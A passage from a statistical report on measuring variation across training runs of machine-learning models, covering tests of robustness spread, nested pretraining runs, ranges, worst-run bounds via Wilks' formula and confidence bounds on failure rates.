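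D'Amour and colleagues reached the same conclusion about ImageNet and ObjectNet with a permutation test. They compared the spread in accuracy among their 50 ResNet-50 models and among their 30 BiT models with the spread expected if errors fell among the models at random. On ordinary ImageNet images, chance would often produce as much variation as they saw (*p* = 0.203 for ResNet-50 and 0.474 for BiT). On ObjectNet, it almost never would (*p* = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and 0.000 after rounding for BiT).

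The binomial formula gives a quick upper bound on the noise from independent errors. The pixelated version of ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, and ResNet-50's average accuracy on it was 19.7%, so the binomial standard deviation is 0.18 points. The observed standard deviation across runs was 2.4 points, so test noise can explain less than 1% of the variance.

The retinal study is harder to judge because its shifted test was small. D'Amour and colleagues scored their ten models on 287 photographs from the unseen camera and 3,712 ordinary ones. The formula for accuracy doesn't apply directly to their score, the AUROC, because it isn't an average of right and wrong answers. They instead estimated the error of each standard deviation with the *jackknife*, which leaves out one observation at a time and measures how much the result changes. The standard deviation across models was larger on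 the unseen camera, with *z* = 2.47 and a one-sided *p* of 0.007.

The *z* value means that the gap between the two standard deviations is larger than their sampling error, but the gap may still come partly from test noise, which inflates the standard deviation more on 287 photographs than on 3,712. If all ten models were equally good and disagreed equally often per photograph on both sets, the noise would be √(3712/287), or 3.6, times as large on the smaller one. By a rough calculation, a jackknife over photographs would then give an expected *z* of about 2, even though the models do not differ. The calibration curves from the previous section are better evidence that the models behave differently on the new camera, although they cover only two of the ten.

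A fairer comparison uses groups of the same size, as D'Amour and colleagues did with ten models that classify skin conditions from photographs. They divided the ordinary test set by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, so the study concerns uneven performance across patients, not performance on a new source of images. For the permutation test, they shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and recalculated the variance of accuracy in random groups of the same sizes.

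| Skin type | Images | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the scores on type IV varied across models by more than group size would explain. If there were no real differences, at least one of four independent tests would give a *p* of 0.03 or less about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory. The shuffling also mixes easy and hard images. If models disagree more often on type IV images, their scores on those images will vary more even when no model is consistently better.

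### Two halves of a robustness test

Jordan's split-half comparison also works for small studies, because the correlation between the two halves shows how much of the variance comes from real differences between runs. A run's true quality affects its scores on both halves, but the noise in each half is independent. The expected correlation is therefore roughly the variance of true scores divided by the total variance of scores on one half.

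Le and Cao applied this to their ten networks per dataset, which they scored by provable resistance to small pixel changes. This is adversarial robustness, a different property from performance on data from another source. Each half contained 50 images, and they repeated the comparison for several sizes of pixel change. The lowest correlation was 0.966 on handwritten digits and 0.311 on images of Mars. With only ten networks, the 95% interval around the Mars correlation runs from about −0.40 to 0.79, and that correlation is the lowest of several. The Mars networks may therefore be more consistent than it suggests.

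Le and Cao argue that the choice of test images is unlikely to explain variation this large. The binomial check supports this for the digits. At the pixel change with the widest spread, the standard deviation was 28.9 points, while independent errors on 100 test images can add at most 5.0 points of noise, or 3% of the variance. On Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six sizes of pixel change, and the binomial limit was between 4.2 and 5.0. Noise could account for up to half of the variance at one of these sizes and up to nine tenths at another. Testing more images would therefore reduce the variation on Mars but would hardly change it on the digits.

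### Models that sample their outputs

If a model samples its outputs, a team can measure the sampling noise directly by testing the same model several times. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, did this with small agents that search a 7 × 7 grid for a red ball, seeing only the cells in front of them. The study trained two network designs with 30 seeds each and tested every agent on the same 64 maps. It then replayed the maps three times with the weights fixed, so only the randomly sampled actions changed. The test maps came from the same generator as the training maps, but the method also works for tests on shifted data.

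The analysis splits the result of each episode, 1 for success and 0 for failure, into independent parts. One part is the effect of the training seed and another the difficulty of the map. The *seed × map* part covers maps that suit some seeds better than others, and the last part is the noise from sampling. To separate them, the calculation compares *mean squares*, which measure how much results vary at each level. For 64 maps and 3 replays,

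sampling variance = MS(replays)

seed × map variance = (MS(seed × map) − MS(replays)) / 3

seed variance = (MS(seeds) − MS(seed × map)) / (64 × 3)

Each line subtracts the variation that the smaller sources would cause alone. For the simpler design, a network without memory, the reported variances imply mean squares of about 0.131, 0.187 and 0.801, so the last line gives (0.801 − 0.187)/192 = 0.0032.

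A run's score averages over 64 maps, which shrinks the map-level terms but not the seed term.

| Source | Variance in one episode | Contribution to the variance of a run's score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 58% |
| Seed × map | 0.0184 | 0.0003 | 5% |
| Sampled actions | 0.1313 | 0.0021 | 37% |

The total variance is 0.0055, a standard deviation of 7.4 points, while the training seed alone gives 5.7. Replaying each map ten times would reduce the total standard deviation to about 6.1 points, and no number of replays could reduce it below 5.9. Even with 30 seeds, the seed variance is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.0012 to 0.0053, or a standard deviation of 3.5 to 7.3 points.

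Map difficulty had a variance of 0.0911 per episode. The table omits this variance because every run played the same maps. It is the same quantity as the variance of *p*ᵢ in the binomial formula, and including it would make the test noise about 1.6 times too large.

Pass-or-fail verdicts can be much noisier than scores. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, meaning that its success rate passed a threshold at two consecutive checks during training. For the agents with memory, 76% of the variance in this verdict came from the evaluation. Replaying the saved checkpoints changed the verdict for 8 of 30 agents. A count of runs below a threshold is also noisy if many runs score close to it.

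### Runs that share a pretrained model

Models fine-tuned from one pretrained model, like the 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues, are not independent draws from the full pipeline of pretraining and fine-tuning.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five BERT models that differed only in the seed and fine-tuned each of them 20 times per task. This gives 100 models per task but only five pretraining runs. For the task of rating how similar two sentences are, they measured how closely each model's ratings followed gender stereotypes about jobs by correlating the ratings with the actual percentage of women in each occupation. Across the 100 models, this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

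The usual measure of how much the shared stage matters is the *intraclass correlation*, written ρ. It is the share of the total variance that lies between pretrained models. With *k* pretrained models and *m* fine-tunings of each, the average of all *km* scores is as precise as the average of

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent runs of the full pipeline. This is the *effective sample size*. If ρ = 0, the fine-tuned models are as good as independent, and if ρ = 1 only the *k* pretrained models count. However large *m* gets, the effective size stays below *k*/ρ.

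D'Amour and colleagues report an *F* statistic for each test, the ratio of the variance between pretrained models to the variance within them. *F* can be converted to ρ with the formula ρ = (*F* − 1)/(*F* − 1 + *m*).

| Test of the 100 models | *F* | ρ | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity, ordinary score | 5.66 | 0.19 | 22 |
| Sentence similarity, gender stereotypes | 9.66 | 0.30 | 15 |
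| Pronoun resolution, ordinary score | 48.98 | 0.71 | 7 |
| Pronoun resolution, gender stereotypes | 7.91 | 0.26 | 17 |
| Language inference, ordinary score | 1.71 | 0.03 | 61 |

The effective number of runs varies widely because the same pretrained models matter much more for some tests than for others. Estimates of it are also imprecise. For gender stereotypes in sentence similarity, the standard 95% interval for ρ runs from about 0.10 to 0.80, so the 100 models could be equivalent to between 6 and 34 independent runs. Even that interval is approximate, because D'Amour and colleagues doubt that the assumptions of the F test hold.

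The effective sample size applies only to the average. The spread between pretrained models is still estimated from only five models, so the wide chi-square limits for five runs apply to it, and fine-tuning each model 1,000 times would not narrow them.

To measure how large the spread between pretrained models can be, Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small networks on statements about distances, angles and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each one on a new type of question about angles, using cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The shifted test mixed cities from the two groups. The final pretraining losses of all 278 networks fell within a 5% band, but their best accuracy on the shifted test ranged from 7% to 50%.

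To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven pretrained networks with 14 seeds each. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance, but they had chosen the seven networks to cover the whole range from worst to best, which increases the differences between them. With 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds and ten fine-tunings each, the share was 73.6%, which is the better estimate for a new pretraining run. Using these shares as ρ, the 98 models in the first design are equivalent to about 8 independent runs, and the 430 in the second to about 56.

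A single ρ also hides differences between the pretrained networks. One of the seven never scored above 10% with any fine-tuning seed, while another scored from 9% to 31%. Fine-tuning one network many times therefore does not show how much another network's scores would vary across seeds.

The setting is artificial, and there is less evidence from real language models. Yang and Park fine-tuned ten public versions of the language model Pythia at each of two sizes. Versions of the same size differed only in their pretraining seed. Accuracy on a test of combining separately learned facts ranged from 21% to 32% at the smaller size and from 30% to 54% at the larger. This comparison used one fine-tuning seed per version, so the ranges mix the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds.

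Nested runs are especially poor at finding rare outcomes. Of the 278 synthetic networks, 15 reached 30% or more on the shifted test. Picking five of the 278 at random and fine-tuning each 20 times would miss all 15 about 75% of the time. With 100 separate pretraining runs, the chance of getting no such network would be about 0.4%. These rare outcomes are good ones, but the same arithmetic applies to rare bad ones.

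## The range and the worst run observed

Many papers give the lowest and highest scores instead of a standard deviation. The difference between these scores is the *range*, which is 16 points in the five-run example. The range is easy to compute and read, but it depends on the number of runs. A sixth run can only widen it or leave it unchanged.

### How the range grows with the number of runs

If the scores are normally distributed, the highest run is on average as far above the mean as the lowest is below it, so the expected range is twice the expected distance from the mean to the worst run. For a given number of runs, both expected values are fixed multiples of σ. Quality engineers call the multiple for the range *d*₂.

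| Runs | Expected range (*d*₂) | Expected distance of the worst run below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13σ | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 1.69σ | 0.85σ |
| 5 | 2.33σ | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 3.08σ | 1.54σ |
| 50 | 4.50σ | 2.25σ |
| 100 | 5.02σ | 2.51σ |

The growth slows but does not stop. *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) gives a formula for *d*₂ up to 1,000 runs, where *d*₂ reaches about 6.5.

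Ranges from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable. Suppose two labs both report a range of 6 points, one from five runs and the other from 100. Dividing by *d*₂ gives an estimated σ of 2.6 points for the first lab and 1.2 for the second. The worst score also depends on the number of runs, and is expected to be lower when there are more of them. For a pipeline with a mean of 72.2% and a σ of 6.26 points, the expected worst score is 64.9% with five runs and 56.5% with 100.

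A narrow range from very few runs can also be luck. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error under safety constraints, compared 95% confidence intervals for the mean from three seeds and from 20. More runs should narrow the interval, but on two of the eight tasks it was wider with 20 seeds, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 varied more.

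### Estimating σ from a range

The range divided by *d*₂ for the number of runs estimates σ. In the example this gives 16 / 2.33 = 6.9 points, close to the *s* of 6.26 and closer to the bias-corrected 6.66. The range-based 95% interval for σ is 3.8 to 18.8 points, almost the same as the chi-square interval.

This conversion helps when a paper reports only a minimum and a maximum. Medical reviewers often face the same problem when they combine clinical trials, and many used the rule of thumb that σ is a quarter of the range. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2014) point out in *Estimating the sample mean and standard deviation from the sample size* that this rule ignores the number of observations. It is right for about 27 observations, but for the five runs it would give 4.0 points, which is far too low.

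With few runs, the range estimates σ almost as precisely as the corrected *s* does. The SixSigma R package's *Shewhart Constants for Control Charts* lists the standard deviation of the range as 0.864σ for five runs. The expected range is 2.326σ, so the relative error of the σ estimate is 0.864 / 2.326, or 37%, compared with about 36% for the corrected *s*. The gap widens with more runs because the range uses only two of the scores. At 100 runs, the error is about 12% for the range and 7% for the corrected *s*.

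Estimating σ from the range with *d*₂ assumes normally distributed scores. The 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues spanned 66.2 points on subject-object swaps, which would give a σ of 13.2 points. But a normal distribution with that σ and the models' mean of 19% would put about 7% of models below 0% accuracy. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the 100 models as two groups, one that used syntax with some success and one that failed badly, so *d*₂ does not apply to them.

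### The chance that the next run is worse

One fact about the worst run needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose a team has made *n* runs and is about to make another. All *n* + 1 runs are independent draws from the same pipeline, so each is equally likely to turn out the lowest. The new run is therefore the lowest with probability

1 / (*n* + 1)

After five runs, the chance that a new run scores below the lowest of the five is one in six, or 17%. If ties are possible, the chance is at most 17%.

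A new run is the lowest with probability 1/(*n* + 1) and the highest with the same probability, so it falls between the minimum and maximum of the first *n* runs with probability (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). The sample range therefore covers that share of the run distribution on average. With five runs the share is 4/6, or 67%, so about a third of future models will fall outside a five-run range, averaged over all the samples a team might have drawn.

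Both numbers concern a single future run, but a team that plans to retrain its model every month needs to know how likely it is that *all* the later runs will stay above the worst one so far. By the same symmetry, the lowest of *n* old runs and *m* new ones is equally likely to be any of the *n* + *m*, so all the new runs stay above the old worst with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*).

| Runs made | Next run is a new worst | Average coverage of the range | None of the next 20 runs is a new worst |
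|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 13% |
| 5 | 17% | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | 9% | 82% | 33% |
| 20 | 5% | 90% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 98% | 83% |

In the example, the next model has an 83% chance of scoring at least 62%, in the sense that the rule "the next run will match or beat the worst of the first five" holds five times out of six. The chance that 20 further models all score at least 62% is only 20%. The rule also can't be used to estimate how far below 62% a new worst run would fall.

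Resampling from the BERT runs shows how easily a small study misses the bad ones. Pick five of the 100 models at random and ask whether any of them is among the ten worst. The chance that none is equals

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.58

Most five-run studies of that pipeline would therefore have included none of the worst tenth of its runs. Ten runs would miss them all 33% of the time, and 20 runs 10% of the time.

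### Why a low quantile replaces the worst possible run

A normal distribution has no lower limit, so a pipeline with normally distributed scores has no worst possible run. Accuracy does have a lower limit, 0%, and some of the BERT models reached it on the swaps. For most pipelines, though, it isn't useful to know that a model could in principle get every example wrong.

Even when a worst possible run exists, a sample of runs gives almost no information about it. Two pipelines could have the same distribution of runs, except that one run in 10,000 of the second collapses to 0%. Their worst possible scores would be far apart, but 99% of the time, 100 runs of the second would include no collapse and would look just like 100 runs of the first.

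In *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) make the same objection to the best run. Even if the whole distribution is known, what "best" means depends on the number of runs to choose from.

The 5th percentile avoids this problem. It has a definite value for every pipeline, that value is nearly the same for the two imaginary ones, and more runs bring the estimate closer to it. The worst of five runs is a poor estimate of the 5th percentile because, on average, a sixth of the distribution lies below that run, which puts it near the 17th percentile. It takes 19 runs for the average share below the worst run to fall to 5%, and still more to put a confidence bound on the percentile.

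### The average of the worst runs

A quantile does not depend on how bad the runs below it are, so two pipelines can have the same 5th percentile even if the failures of one are mild and those of the other are total. The average score of the worst share α of runs, which finance calls *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), does reflect this difference. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) uses CVaR across training runs. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies it to repeated episodes of each trained agent, which measures the risk of a bad episode after training but not the risk of a bad training run.

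With five runs and α = 0.2, the worst fifth is one run, so the average is the minimum, 62%. With α = 0.4, it is the mean of the two lowest scores, 66.5%. The average of the worst 5% is the same as the minimum when there are 20 or fewer runs.

The estimate is also optimistic in small samples. For a normal distribution, the true average of the worst fifth is 1.40σ below the mean, but the worst of five runs is on average only 1.16σ below it. With 50 runs, the gap between the estimate and the true value shrinks from 0.24σ to about 0.03σ.

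Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, gave each language model 50 attempts at tasks that involve collecting records from a deliberately faulty data service. GPT-5 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 had nearly the same mean score, 0.930 and 0.924, but their worst fifths averaged 0.720 and 0.799. The seeds changed the faults in the service, not the models, so the gap reflects unreliable execution by fixed models.

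Zhang and colleagues also report the minimum as "an estimate of the deployment floor". Any error in this estimate is optimistic, because the true floor may be lower than the lowest observed score but cannot be higher.

### Minimum and maximum over five runs

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two instruction-following language models on ordinary, harmless question-and-answer data. They repeated each fine-tuning with five seeds and gave every resulting model 440 unsafe requests. The harmfulness score is the share of requests the model fulfilled, so the highest score is the worst run. The error bands in their graphs run from the lowest to the highest score among the five models.

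The widest range they report is for the one-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes over the Dolly dataset. Its harmfulness varied from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

The band from 0.73 to 0.82 is much weaker than a 95% interval, because a sixth model would have about a one in six chance of scoring above it and the same chance of scoring below it. Dividing the range of 0.09 by *d*₂ gives a σ of about 0.039, with a 95% interval from 0.021 to 0.106.

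Fraser and colleagues singled out this band as the most extreme case among 40 combinations of model, dataset, number of passes and sampling temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). The widest of many ranges tends to overstate the underlying σ, and the calculation above does not correct for that.

The band also contains noise from the test. With 440 requests and an average score near 0.78, independent errors could have a standard deviation of up to 0.020, which would spread five equally harmful models over as much as 0.046, half the band. When Fraser and colleagues tested one fine-tuned model five times at the higher temperature, the scores also varied enough that a lucky or unlucky evaluation could change a researcher's interpretation.

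Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful than the originals in every case, so the study's main result does not depend on the width of the band. The effect of temperature on the Llama models is less certain. The average over five seeds was always higher at the higher temperature, but the bands overlapped, and a team with only one seed might have concluded the opposite.

With so few runs, a paper can print every score. *Why2Speak* (2026) does this for two reward objectives in reinforcement learning, with three seeds each. Its measure of behavioural dependence was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 under the first objective, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 under the second. The sign differs between seeds under the first objective, and the paper concludes that the variation between runs is larger than the difference between the objectives.

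The full list also lets a reader check whether the first objective is less stable than the second, a claim the paper does not make. The standard deviations are 0.091 and 0.024, a ratio of 3.8. With three runs each, the ratio would have to reach 6.2 to establish that the first objective is less stable, so these runs don't establish it.

### The best of several runs

Teams often train several models and report the score of the best one, which also depends on how many they trained. Bajgar and colleagues trained a reading-comprehension model 197 times with randomly chosen settings and calculated the expected test accuracy when a team keeps the model with the best validation score. It was 61.3% for a single run, 63.3% for the best of five and 63.5% for the best of 20. Readers can't adjust for this if a paper reports only its best model and not the number of runs.

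Their remedy is to report the *expected* best of a stated number of runs, estimated from a larger sample. The same method makes worst runs comparable. In the five-run example, averaging the lower score in each of the ten possible pairs gives 68.5%, which can be compared with the worst score from a study that made only two runs. The method works only for numbers of runs no larger than the sample. Estimating the expected worst of 100 runs from five requires assuming a shape for the distribution.

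The gain from picking the best run depends on how well the score used for picking predicts the score that matters. If both scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the expected gain from picking the best of five runs is 1.163 × ρ × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the score that matters. Jordan found very little gain for the smaller of his two BERT models, where the top 15% of seeds on the validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data.

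For robustness, ρ is often near zero, as it was for D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 classifiers on damaged images. Their σ on pixelated images was 2.4 points, so choosing the best of five runs by ordinary accuracy would gain only about 0.8 points even if ρ were 0.28. Choosing by accuracy on pixelated images would gain 2.8 points, but the team would need labelled pixelated images before deployment, and a separate set to measure the chosen model fairly.

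## How many runs it takes to bound the bad ones

With 19 runs, an average of 5% of the run distribution lies below the worst run, but this share varies a lot from sample to sample. In about 38% of 19-run samples, more than 5% of future runs would score below the worst one seen. To promise something about future runs, a team needs a value that is low enough in nearly every sample it could have drawn. This is a *lower tolerance bound*, a value computed from the sample that, with stated confidence, at least a stated share of future runs will exceed.

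### The worst run as a bound

The worst run can serve as a lower tolerance bound without any assumption about the shape of the run distribution. For a given share *q*, such as 5%, let *Q* be the *q*-quantile, the score that this share of all possible runs falls below. *Q* is unknown, but the argument doesn't need its value.

1. A single run scores below *Q* with probability *q*, and at or above it with probability 1 − *q*.
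2. Since the runs are independent, all *n* of them score at or above *Q* with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ.
3. Otherwise at least one run scores below *Q*, and then so does the worst run. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.
4. If the worst run is below *Q*, then at least a share 1 − *q* of all possible runs score higher than the worst run.

Let δ be the risk of error that the team accepts, for example 5% for 95% confidence. The worst run is a valid bound if (1 − *q*)ⁿ is at most δ. Taking logarithms gives the number of runs:

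*n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − *q*)

For the 5th percentile at 95% confidence, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the team needs 59 runs.

| Quantile to bound | Runs at 90% confidence | Runs at 95% confidence | Runs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5th percentile | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1st percentile | 230 | 299 | 459 |

Bounding the *q*-quantile at 95% confidence takes roughly 3/*q* runs, so going from the 10th percentile to the 1st takes ten times as many. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about one and a half times as many.

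The number of runs has to be rounded up. Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, derive the same formula but give 58 for the 5% case, because they round 58.4 to the nearest whole number. With 58 runs the confidence is 94.9%, just short of 95%, and they note that engineers use 59.

Accuracy on a finite test set can take only certain values, so two runs can tie. The bound still holds if "exceed" becomes "equal or exceed". Dependence between runs is a more serious problem, because step 2 multiplies probabilities, which requires the runs to be independent. For example, the 100 BERT models that D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned from five pretrained ones do not count as 100 independent runs.

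### The five-run example

In the five-run example, the worst score is 62%. The worst of five runs has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, chance of falling below the 5th percentile. In the other 77% of sets of five runs, the 5th percentile is lower than any score the team saw.

For five runs and 95% confidence, (1 − *q*)⁵ = 0.05, so 1 − *q* is the fifth root of 0.05, or 0.549, and *q* is 0.451. The worst of five runs therefore bounds only the 45th percentile, which is not much below the median. In the example, we can say with 95% confidence that at least 55% of runs will score 62% or higher. Stronger claims from five runs are possible only with less confidence.

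| Claim about future runs | Confidence from five runs |
|---|---|
| At least 50% will score 62% or higher | 97% |
| At least 55% | 95% |
| At least 70% | 83% |
| At least 80% | 67% |
| At least 90% | 41% |
| At least 95% | 23% |
| At least 99% | 5% |

From the five runs, we can be 90% confident that between 1% and 45% of future models will score below 62%. The 45% is the highest share that would not make the sample surprising, rather than a prediction.

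Five runs are more informative about the upper limit of the 5th percentile. The 5th percentile lies above the second-lowest score only if at least two of the five runs fell in the worst 5% of the distribution, which happens 2.3% of the time. So the team can say with 97.7% confidence that the 5th percentile is no higher than 71%, but its only lower limit is 0%. A handful of runs can therefore establish that bad runs score at least somewhat poorly, but can't rule out much lower scores.

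### Wilks' formula in nuclear safety analysis

The statistician Samuel Wilks published the method in 1941, in *Determination of Sample Sizes for Setting Tolerance Limits*. His equation gives the sample size needed to know, with a chosen probability, that a desired proportion of a continuous population lies between the sample's lowest and highest values (summarised in *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes*). The version above uses only the lowest value.

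Nuclear engineers now rely heavily on Wilks' formula. To check that a reactor would survive an accident such as a loss of coolant, they simulate it many times with a computer code, drawing the uncertain inputs at random, and compare the results with a safety limit. The rules require a "high probability" that the limit holds, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance proposes 95% as sufficient, according to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*. Each run takes time, but the formula requires only 59, however the code works internally. High values are the dangerous ones here, so the largest of the 59 results is an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, which engineers call a 95/95 statement. *Statistical Foundation for Decision Making in Nuclear Safety–Related Problems* (Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2014) describes methods of this kind as the most common way to reach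 such a statement. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with established regulation.

The 59-run bound is pessimistic. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) compared it with the true 95th percentile of a normal distribution, which lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The bound averaged 2.313 standard deviations above the mean, about 41% too far. If a pipeline's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 72.2% and a σ of 6.26 points, the true 5th percentile is 61.9%, but the worst of 59 runs would score 57.7% on average.

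Whether this is a fault depends on who bears the consequences of an error. Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, observes that a regulator may see an advantage in less efficient methods because they add safety margin. A team comparing two training methods has less reason to want that margin, since a pessimistic bound can lead it to reject a pipeline that is good enough.

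### The second-worst run and beyond

A team with more than 59 runs can get a bound closer to the true 5th percentile by using a later *order statistic*. The *k*-th order statistic is the *k*-th lowest score in the sample, so the worst run is the first. The *k*-th lowest score lies below the *q*-quantile exactly when at least *k* of the *n* runs do. The number of runs below the quantile follows the binomial distribution, so the probability is

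1 − Σ C(*n*, *j*) *q*ʲ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from 0 to *k* − 1

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* runs out of *n*. With *k* = 1, only the term (1 − *q*)ⁿ remains, which gives the earlier result. Murphy (1948), in *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits*, published graphs of the solutions for samples of up to 500, at 90%, 95% and 99% confidence.

Using the second-lowest score as a lower bound on the 5th percentile at 95% confidence requires 93 runs. With 93 runs, the probability that none falls below the 5th percentile is 0.0085 and the probability that exactly one does is 0.0415, which add up to just under 0.05. The table lists more cases at the same confidence level. Its last column is the average value of the bound for the normal pipeline above, whose true 5th percentile is 61.9%.

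| Score used as the bound | Runs needed | Average share of future runs below it | Average bound in the normal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 59 | 1.7% | 57.7% |
| 2nd lowest | 93 | 2.1% | 59.0% |
| 3rd lowest | 124 | 2.4% | 59.5% |
| 4th lowest | 153 | 2.6% | 59.8% |
| 7th lowest | 234 | 3.0% | 60.3% |

All five bounds carry the same guarantee. The only benefit of more runs is that the bound tends to be less pessimistic, and even this can fail in a particular pair of samples. Pál and Makai point out that the second-worst of 93 results may not be milder than the worst of 58.

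Wilks' two-ended calculation also gives 93 as the number of runs needed for the range from lowest to highest to contain at least 95% of the run distribution with 95% confidence. With five runs, we can be 95% confident only that the range contains at least 34% of the distribution, about half of what it covers on average.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) list all 59 scores of one pipeline in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*. The pipeline fine-tunes BERT on 500 examples to detect false answers to questions. Fifty of the 59 runs scored above 95%, and the three lowest scored 79.8%, 86.0% and 89.8%. Each of these three order statistics gives a different bound. With 95% confidence each, at least 95% of runs will score 79.8% or higher, at least 92% will score 86.0% or higher, and about 90% or more will score 89.8% or higher. The higher the bound, the fewer runs it covers. The team has to choose one claim before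 it sees the scores, because computing all three and reporting whichever looks best lowers the confidence in the reported claim below 95%.

### An interval for a low quantile

The same binomial sum gives a two-sided confidence interval for the quantile. The *q*-quantile lies between the *r*-th and the *s*-th lowest scores if at least *r* but fewer than *s* runs fall below it. With 100 runs, an average of five fall below the 5th percentile. The chance that the number is from two to nine is 93.5%, so the 2nd and 10th lowest scores bracket the 5th percentile with 93.5% confidence. Extending the interval to the 11th lowest score raises the confidence to 95.1%.

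Pál and Makai tested an interval of this kind on simulated data. They drew four samples of 100 values from a skewed distribution whose 95th percentile was 27.7. High values were the bad ones, as in a reactor analysis, so they used the 91st and 100th smallest values, which correspond to the 10th lowest and the lowest in a robustness study. All four intervals contained 27.7. The narrowest ran from 22.7 to 33.3, and the widest, from 23.3 to 53.1, was almost three times as wide. The bad end of the interval is a single extreme value, so it varies a lot between samples even with 100 observations.

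A lower bound on the 5th percentile at 95% confidence takes at least 59 runs. Five runs are enough only for an interval around the median. The true median lies outside the range of five runs only if all five fall on the same side of it, which has probability 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.25%. In the example, the range from 62% to 78% is therefore a 94% interval for the pipeline's median score.

### Counting runs below a bar

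Many teams have a minimum score in mind from the start, for example because a clinic would not accept a model below it. This report calls that score the *bar*. A run fails if it scores below the bar, and the *failure rate* is the probability that a new run fails.

Bounding the failure rate is equivalent to bounding a quantile, since at most 5% of runs fail if and only if the 5th percentile is at or above the bar. The difference is whether the team fixes the share of runs and looks for a score, or fixes the score and looks for the share. If 59 runs all clear the bar, the failure rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence.

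In a later paper, *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis* (2013), Pál and Makai recommend counting the runs that fall below a bar over reporting the worst of 59 results, which they object is not repeatable. In 1,000 simulated samples of 59 from the same skewed distribution, the worst value ranged from 22 to 132. It fell short of the true 95th percentile in 60 samples, close to the formula's prediction of about 48. If a team repeats the whole procedure, the worst result from the second set of runs is worse than that from the first half the time. Any number computed from a random sample varies between samples, and this doesn't make the bound wrong, but the bound from one set of 59 runs is not a fixed property of the pipeline. Counting is less sensitive to extremes, because a run far below the bar counts the same as a run just below it.

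The standard bound for a count is due to C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson, who published it in 1934. Suppose *k* of *n* runs failed. For any assumed failure rate *b*, the binomial distribution gives the probability of seeing *k* or fewer failures. This probability falls as *b* rises. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the largest *b* for which the probability is still at least δ. Higher failure rates would make so few failures too unlikely. If no run failed, the probability of no failures is (1 − *b*)ⁿ, and the bound is

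1 − δ^(1/*n*)

If five runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.451, or about 45%. A pipeline that fails one time in five would produce five runs without a failure 33% of the time, and one that fails one time in ten would do so 59% of the time.

The table shows the bounds for the five scores 62%, 71%, 74%, 76% and 78% at four possible bars. Each bound holds with 95% confidence on its own. The lower bound comes from applying the same reasoning to the probability of seeing *k* or more failures.

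| Bar | Failed runs | Lower bound on the failure rate | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 of 5 | 0% | 45% |
| 70% | 1 of 5 | 1% | 66% |
| 73% | 2 of 5 | 8% | 81% |
| 75% | 3 of 5 | 19% | 92% |

One or two failures in five runs are enough to rule out the claim that failures almost never happen. With a bar of 73%, the team can say that more than 7% of runs fail. But even five runs without a failure could not support the claim that fewer than 45% of runs fail.

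Larger samples give useful upper bounds. For 100 runs, Pál and Makai's limits on the success rate convert to upper bounds on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, of 3.0% with no failures, 4.7% with one and 6.2% with two. A team that wants to claim a failure rate of at most 5% can therefore have no more than one failure in 100 runs.

### Thirty-six pipelines with 59 runs each

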